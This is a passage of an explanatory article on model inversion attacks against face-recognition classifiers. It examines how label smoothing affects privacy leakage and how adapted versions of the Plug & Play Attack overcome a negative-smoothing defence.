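The last inner layer of a classifier represents each picture as a list of features, much as FaceNet does. In the positively smoothed model, pictures of the same person formed tight, well-separated clusters, while the clusters in the negatively smoothed model overlapped more. Müller and colleagues had observed the tightening in 2019 and explained that smoothing trains a network to place every picture close to a template for its own class and equally far from the templates of the other classes.

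They also found that smoothing erases information about how much a particular picture resembles the other classes. Leakage still rises because an inversion attack doesn't need that information. It looks for the features that a person's pictures have in common, and a tight cluster makes those clearer.

Label smoothing can therefore have the opposite effect on an attack with a different aim. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, studied systems in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate result to a server. The attacker tries to rebuild the individual picture from that result. Positive smoothing made this harder in the deeper layers, where the results for pictures of the same class had become too alike to tell apart.

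To find out where smoothing interferes with PPA, Struppek and colleagues used each of the three FaceScrub models in turn for one stage of the attack and the hard-label model for the other stages. They first varied the model used to pick starting faces from the same 10,000 random ones, then the model used to guide the optimisation from the same starting faces, and finally the model used to select the best 50 of 200 finished faces per person.

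| Stage carried out with each model | α = 0.1 | Hard labels | α = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the starting faces | 86.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| Optimising the faces | 85.4% | 83.3% | 17.1% |
| Selecting the final faces | 96.6% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

The first two tests left out the final selection, which is why their figures are lower. The negatively smoothed model led to worse starting faces, but it weakened the attack mostly during optimisation. Using it for that stage alone cut attack accuracy from 83.3 to 17.1 per cent.

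Unstable gradients may explain why negative smoothing lowers the leakage. The researchers followed 1,000 faces through the optimisation and compared the direction of the gradient at each step with its direction at the previous one. The direction stayed fairly steady with hard labels or positive smoothing but kept changing with negative smoothing, where later gradients often pointed sideways or even backwards, so one step could undo another. The same happened with cross-entropy, which rules out the Poincaré loss as the cause.

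*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the quality of the gradient matters so much. It found that even an ordinary classifier's gradients are mostly noise to an attacker. The generator filters out much of that noise because it can only change a picture into another picture it is able to produce. Models were easier to invert when they were trained so that more of the gradient pointed towards pictures the generator can produce. A negatively smoothed model may be hard to attack because so little of its gradient is usable.

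A search with unreliable directions will fail even if the model still contains the face. Smith and colleagues later adapted the attack and raised its accuracy against a negatively smoothed FaceScrub model from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent.

### Where the protection is weak

The protection also varies with the classifier's design. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing lowered attack accuracy to 9.4 per cent for a ResNeXt-50 but only to 40.7 per cent for a DenseNet-121. On CelebA, it lowered attack accuracy for the DenseNet-121 only from 76.5 to 72.7 per cent. That model's test accuracy didn't fall either, so the negative factor may have had little effect on its training. In the rerun by Torp and colleagues, negative smoothing did not protect a CelebA ResNet-18, which had an attack accuracy of 66.7 per cent compared with 63.4 per cent for the undefended model. Good results on a ResNet-152 do not carry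 over to every design, so a developer would have to test the defence on their own model.

Negative smoothing also tends to worsen calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence scores and its accuracy. For the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.15. This is a problem if a system uses the confidence score to decide when to ask a person for a second opinion.

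Positive smoothing does not guarantee good calibration, although developers often use it for this purpose and Müller and colleagues found that it helped in their tests. In the 2024 paper, it gave a larger calibration error than negative smoothing in five of the six pairings of classifier and dataset. For the CelebA ResNet-152, the error was 0.45 even though the model was 95 per cent accurate, so its confidence in its correct answers must have been far too low.

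Struppek and colleagues also ran seven other attacks or attack variants on small CelebA images, using an older type of classifier, VGG-16. Positive smoothing raised attack accuracy in six cases, and negative smoothing clearly lowered it in five. Negative smoothing barely changed the accuracy of the PLGMI attack, which was 71 per cent with hard labels and 72 per cent with negative smoothing. However, the pictures it produced became poor and nearly identical, and the researchers suspect that the attack had produced adversarial examples.

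Negative smoothing greatly weakened one of the two attacks that use no gradients but barely affected the other. Gyojin Han's attack, which works from the prediction scores, fell from 52 to 19 per cent, though the test covered only 100 people. Unstable gradients can't fully explain that drop, so the scores themselves must have become less informative. BREP-MI, the label-only attack by Mostafa Kahla and colleagues, scored 49.0 per cent with hard labels and 48.7 per cent with the defence. It estimates how far a face lies from the decision boundary by checking when the predicted label changes. Struppek and colleagues think the defence didn't stop it because smoothing alters the scores and logits, which BREP-MI never uses.

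## Whether negative smoothing removes the information or only hides it

A negatively smoothed classifier resists inversion possibly because it holds less information about what each person looks like, or possibly because a particular attack fails to find the information it still holds. The difference matters to anyone who publishes a model, because they cannot recall downloaded copies. If the information is still there, a better attack could recover it years later.

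A successful attack proves that the classifier holds enough information to reconstruct a face, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the attack may simply be weak. In an extreme example, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of a network's training images and trained it until it gave 99.6 per cent of the images their random labels, which it could only do by memorising them. PPA still failed, with a feature distance of 1.25 compared with 0.77 for the normally trained network, because each class was now a random mixture of people with no common features to recover.

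### The first attempts to break the defence

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Struppek and colleagues tried to break their own defence. They attacked the FaceScrub model trained with negative label smoothing, using six versions of PPA that each differed from the original in one respect.

| Change to the attack | Attack accuracy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 1.23 |
| Choosing starting faces from 10,000 instead of 2,000 | 19.2% | 1.18 |
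| Steps ten times smaller | 2.7% | 1.38 |
| Steps ten times larger | 19.4% | 1.26 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the Poincaré loss | 23.6% | 1.01 |
| Added discriminator penalty | 12.0% | 1.22 |
| A loss based directly on the logit | 22.8% | 1.20 |

None of these came close to the 94.3 per cent that PPA reached against the hard-label model. But cross-entropy raised top-5 accuracy from 30.9 to 55.9 per cent and brought the faces clearly closer to the real photographs, even though it had been much worse than the Poincaré loss against an ordinary classifier. The best settings against an undefended model are therefore not necessarily the best against a defended one.

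Struppek and colleagues left open whether someone could adapt existing attacks to negative smoothing. They suggested that an adapted attack could use the distance to the decision boundary. The label-only attack, which their defence had failed to stop, already does this.

### Changing the loss and the step size together

PPA has since become a standard test for new defences. Researchers usually run it with the published loss and step size, even when the defence alters the gradients the attack relies on. *CALoR* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used it as one of seven attacks on its own defence. Part of that defence slightly lowers the classifier's confidence in its training images, so an attack that drives the score towards 1 aims at something other than the real faces. An attacker who knew this could aim for the lower score instead, so a failed attack with fixed settings is weak evidence that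 this part of the defence works.

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues published a broad test of adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face. They compared 13 kinds of target model. One was undefended, and nine were trained in ways that hinder inversion, including negative smoothing. The other three used common training techniques. One of these blended pairs of training images, and two used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly after someone has altered them to mislead it. They trained or obtained each kind in two designs, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, for both FaceScrub and CelebA, and targeted 100 people in each model.

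They kept the generator and the target models the same and changed two settings of PPA at once. They made the initial steps ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, with either ordinary or negatively smoothed targets. For the smoothed targets they used α = −0.05, as in the defence.

The negatively smoothed loss might work because its gradient, unlike that of ordinary cross-entropy, does not vanish at high scores. If the face classifier is confident almost everywhere, like the negatively smoothed network in the toy experiment, the score reaches 1 long before the search finds the right face. The smoothed loss still has a gradient of about −0.05 there, so the attack can keep improving the face.

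The table compares standard PPA with the version that uses large steps and the negatively smoothed loss. The figures are attack accuracies.

| Dataset and design | Undefended, standard PPA | Undefended, adapted PPA | Negative smoothing, standard PPA | Negative smoothing, adapted PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 82.3% | 96.9% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 89.0% | 97.8% | 20.8% | 83.9% |
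| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 45.9% | 69.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 50.3% | 67.4% | 52.8% | 61.1% |

On FaceScrub, most of the apparent protection was a failure of the attack. The feature distance for the negatively smoothed ResNet-152 fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about what standard PPA achieved against the undefended model. The attack reached 46.7 per cent with ordinary cross-entropy and large steps. Struppek and colleagues had tried both changes, with the same step size, but only separately.

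A fair comparison uses the same adapted attack on the defended and undefended models. On FaceScrub, the negatively smoothed ResNet-152 still leaked less than the undefended one under that attack, but its advantage shrank from 72 percentage points to 28. For the DenseNet-169, the advantage shrank from 68 points to 14.

The CelebA results are harder to interpret. Against the negatively smoothed ResNet-152, the adapted attack barely improved on standard PPA, but it did much better against the undefended one, so the defence's advantage grew from 12 points to 34. The smoothed model may hold less information about each face, or the attack may need to be adapted differently for it. The smoothed model was also less accurate than the undefended one, at 80.5 per cent compared with 84.5. For the DenseNet-169, negative smoothing gave no protection against standard PPA and an advantage of only about six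 points against the adapted attack.

The attacks on CelebA may also have been weaker than they could have been. Standard PPA reached only 45.9 per cent against the undefended ResNet-152, compared with 81.8 per cent in the 2024 paper. Smith and colleagues ran 50 rounds of optimisation, whereas Struppek and colleagues used 70 for CelebA, which may explain part of the difference, though the target models also differed.

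Applying the changes to a second attack, IF-GMI, helps show whether they strengthen attacks in general. Smith and colleagues did this on the 13 FaceScrub ResNet-152 models. The attack's accuracy rose on only three, and by far the most on the negatively smoothed one, from 8.7 to 53.2 per cent. Against the undefended model, the unmodified attack remained the best, at 97.6 per cent. In this test, the changes mainly overcame an obstacle that negative smoothing had created.

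An attacker could use the adapted version of PPA without any further access. Smith and colleagues had the advantage of being able to compare settings using an evaluation model trained on the private images. But the same setting gave the best attack accuracy for all eight models in the table, so an attacker could adopt it without making that comparison.

It is also unclear how the classifier's pretraining affects the results. For these high-resolution tests, Struppek's and Smith's teams both used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Yu and colleagues also pretrained target models on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity faces. A classifier that has already learned to tell faces apart may respond differently to negative smoothing, so the ImageNet-based results may not apply to it.

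### The same faces, scored differently

Smith and colleagues also scored the saved reconstructions with a second evaluation model, which had the same Inception-v3 design as the usual one but was trained adversarially. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that people can't see and more on visible structure. On real test photographs, the second model was somewhat less accurate than the usual one, scoring 93.3 per cent compared with 96.9 per cent on FaceScrub and 83.4 per cent compared with 91.2 per cent on CelebA.

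Because the images were the same, any change in the scores came from the evaluation model. With the second evaluation model, standard PPA reached 6.9 per cent accuracy against the negatively smoothed FaceScrub ResNet-152, and the adapted version reached 47.6 per cent. Against the undefended model, they reached 46.3 and 76.4 per cent. These accuracies are lower than with the usual evaluation model, but the adapted attack still recovered about as much from the defended model as standard PPA did from the undefended one. As with the usual evaluation model, there was little progress on the CelebA ResNet-152, where accuracy rose only from 33.3 to 34.6 per cent.

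The two evaluation models disagreed most about target models that had been adversarially trained. For the more strongly trained of the two FaceScrub ResNet-152s, the usual evaluation model recognised 43.0 per cent of standard PPA's reconstructions and the second recognised 90.1 per cent. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual measure understates leakage from such models. But the second evaluation model may also favour these reconstructions, because it was trained in a similar way. FaceNet placed them slightly further from the real photographs (0.85) than reconstructions from the undefended model (0.81). The researchers treat neither evaluation model as ground truth, and they did not ask people to judge the faces. The usual evaluation model accepted many poor likenesses in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, so 69.2 per cent is unlikely to be the rate at which people would recognise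 someone.

### A similar failure with adversarial examples

Struppek and colleagues also claim in their 2024 paper that negative smoothing makes a classifier more robust to adversarial examples. They tested this with several attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps along the gradient. They let PGD change each colour value by at most about 3 per cent of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

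Untargeted PGD succeeded every time against the hard-label FaceScrub ResNet-152 but only 13.9 per cent of the time against the negatively smoothed one. Targeted PGD, normally the harder task, succeeded against the negatively smoothed model 98.5 per cent of the time. An image classified as a chosen wrong person is also no longer classified as the right one, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Misleading changes of the permitted size must therefore have existed for nearly every image, and the untargeted attack must have missed most of them, so its low success rate does not show that the model is robust. This conclusion follows from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.

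A vanishing gradient may again be the reason. An untargeted attack usually tries to increase the loss for the correct class, but an overconfident classifier gives that class a score of almost 1, which makes the gradient almost zero. A targeted attack tries to raise a score that is close to 0, where the gradient is close to −1, so it still has a strong gradient to follow.

Stronger tests of similar models support this reading. Torp and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 1,024 images, with about the same limit on how much each image could be changed. Their negatively smoothed FaceScrub ResNet-152 kept 78.2 per cent accuracy against the untargeted gradient attack. Its accuracy fell to zero against both targeted attacks and to 0.4 per cent against Square, which makes random changes and uses no gradients. The undefended model scored 0.2 per cent against Square and zero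 against the other three attacks. At this size of change, negative smoothing blocked one kind of attack but did not make the classifier robust.

### Does robustness predict leakage?

If negative smoothing does not make a classifier more or less robust, it may not change how much the classifier leaks. This argument depends on a link between robustness and leakage that Torp and colleagues proposed in 2026. They distinguish robust features, such as the visible shape of a face, from non-robust ones, which are faint patterns that help a classifier recognise new pictures but mean nothing to a person. A model that relies on non-robust features can be accurate and still give an attacker little to reconstruct a recognisable face from. Such a model is also easy to mislead, because small changes to an image can alter those patterns.

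To test the link, the researchers measured the accuracy of 18 models on adversarial examples at three very small perturbation sizes. The models were undefended or used one of three defences: MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers of a network on the private images. A formula based on these measurements and on ordinary test accuracy predicted PPA's success with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Separately, they trained ten networks and pushed five of them towards non-robust features. This cut attack accuracy from 84 to 6.5 per cent, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation.

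Torp and colleagues classed negative smoothing with the defences that disrupt an attack's gradients, and did not apply the formula to it. They wrote that it does not remove information about the training data. The adapted attacks later provided the first direct support for that view in their line of work.

In the October study, the same three researchers tested whether the link also held for the methods they had left out. They fitted a new formula to 16 models, again undefended or with the original three defences, and used it to predict leakage from 32 others, four of them negatively smoothed. With standard PPA and the usual evaluation model, the predictions had a pseudo-R² of 0.598. The adapted attacks raised it to 0.655, and adding the second evaluation model raised it to 0.740.

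An overall fit says little about any one defence, but the published coefficients allow a closer look. For the adapted attacks and the usual evaluation model, the formula is

log(m / (1 − m)) = −7.30 + 11.0T + 2.74A₁ + 1.13A₂ − 2.60A₃

Here m is the predicted attack accuracy, T is the test accuracy, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on adversarial examples, from the largest changes to the smallest. The negatively smoothed FaceScrub ResNet-152 had a test accuracy of 0.911 and adversarial accuracies of 0.068, 0.784 and 0.906. With these values, the right-hand side is about 1.44, which corresponds to a predicted attack accuracy of 81 per cent, compared with a measured 69.2 per cent. For standard PPA, the corresponding formula predicts about 60 per cent, but the attack reached only 10.5 per cent.

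The adapted attack brings this model much closer to the general pattern. On the CelebA ResNet-152, the formula predicts 55 per cent and the measured figure was 35.9 per cent. Since the typical error on the held-out models was about 20 points, neither shortfall is large enough to show that negative smoothing removes information. The formula also does not show that an even better attack would close the gap, because it was fitted to only 16 models.

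### Are the gradients really useless?

The work of Peng and colleagues suggests one way to examine the gradients directly. As they showed, a generator filters out any part of a gradient that it cannot follow. Their alignment score measures how much of a gradient g remains:

alignment = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

P projects the gradient onto the directions in which the generator can change an image, and the vertical bars denote length. A score of 1 means that the whole gradient lies in these directions, and 0 means that none of it does. Gradients from ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random vectors. Peng and colleagues also improved several attacks by averaging gradients over altered copies of each image, which strengthens the useful part of the gradient and is another way attackers might adapt.

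If negative smoothing worked by making the gradients useless to a generator, it should lower this score. Smith and colleagues found no such pattern. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 scored 0.216 with negative smoothing and 0.144 without it. On CelebA, the scores were close, at 0.145 with it and 0.158 without. Alignment predicted leakage poorly across the held-out models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085, so a high score does not prove that a model is easy to invert. But the FaceScrub scores count against the idea that the defence works by leaving little of the gradient usable.

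These results are compatible with the unstable gradients that Struppek and colleagues observed. The alignment score describes the gradient at a single step, and a gradient can point in a direction the generator can follow and then turn sharply at the next step. Smith and colleagues also plotted the gradients for two people at an early and a late stage of standard PPA. They could make out the eyes, nose and mouth in all four images from the negatively smoothed FaceScrub model, although standard PPA mostly failed against that model.
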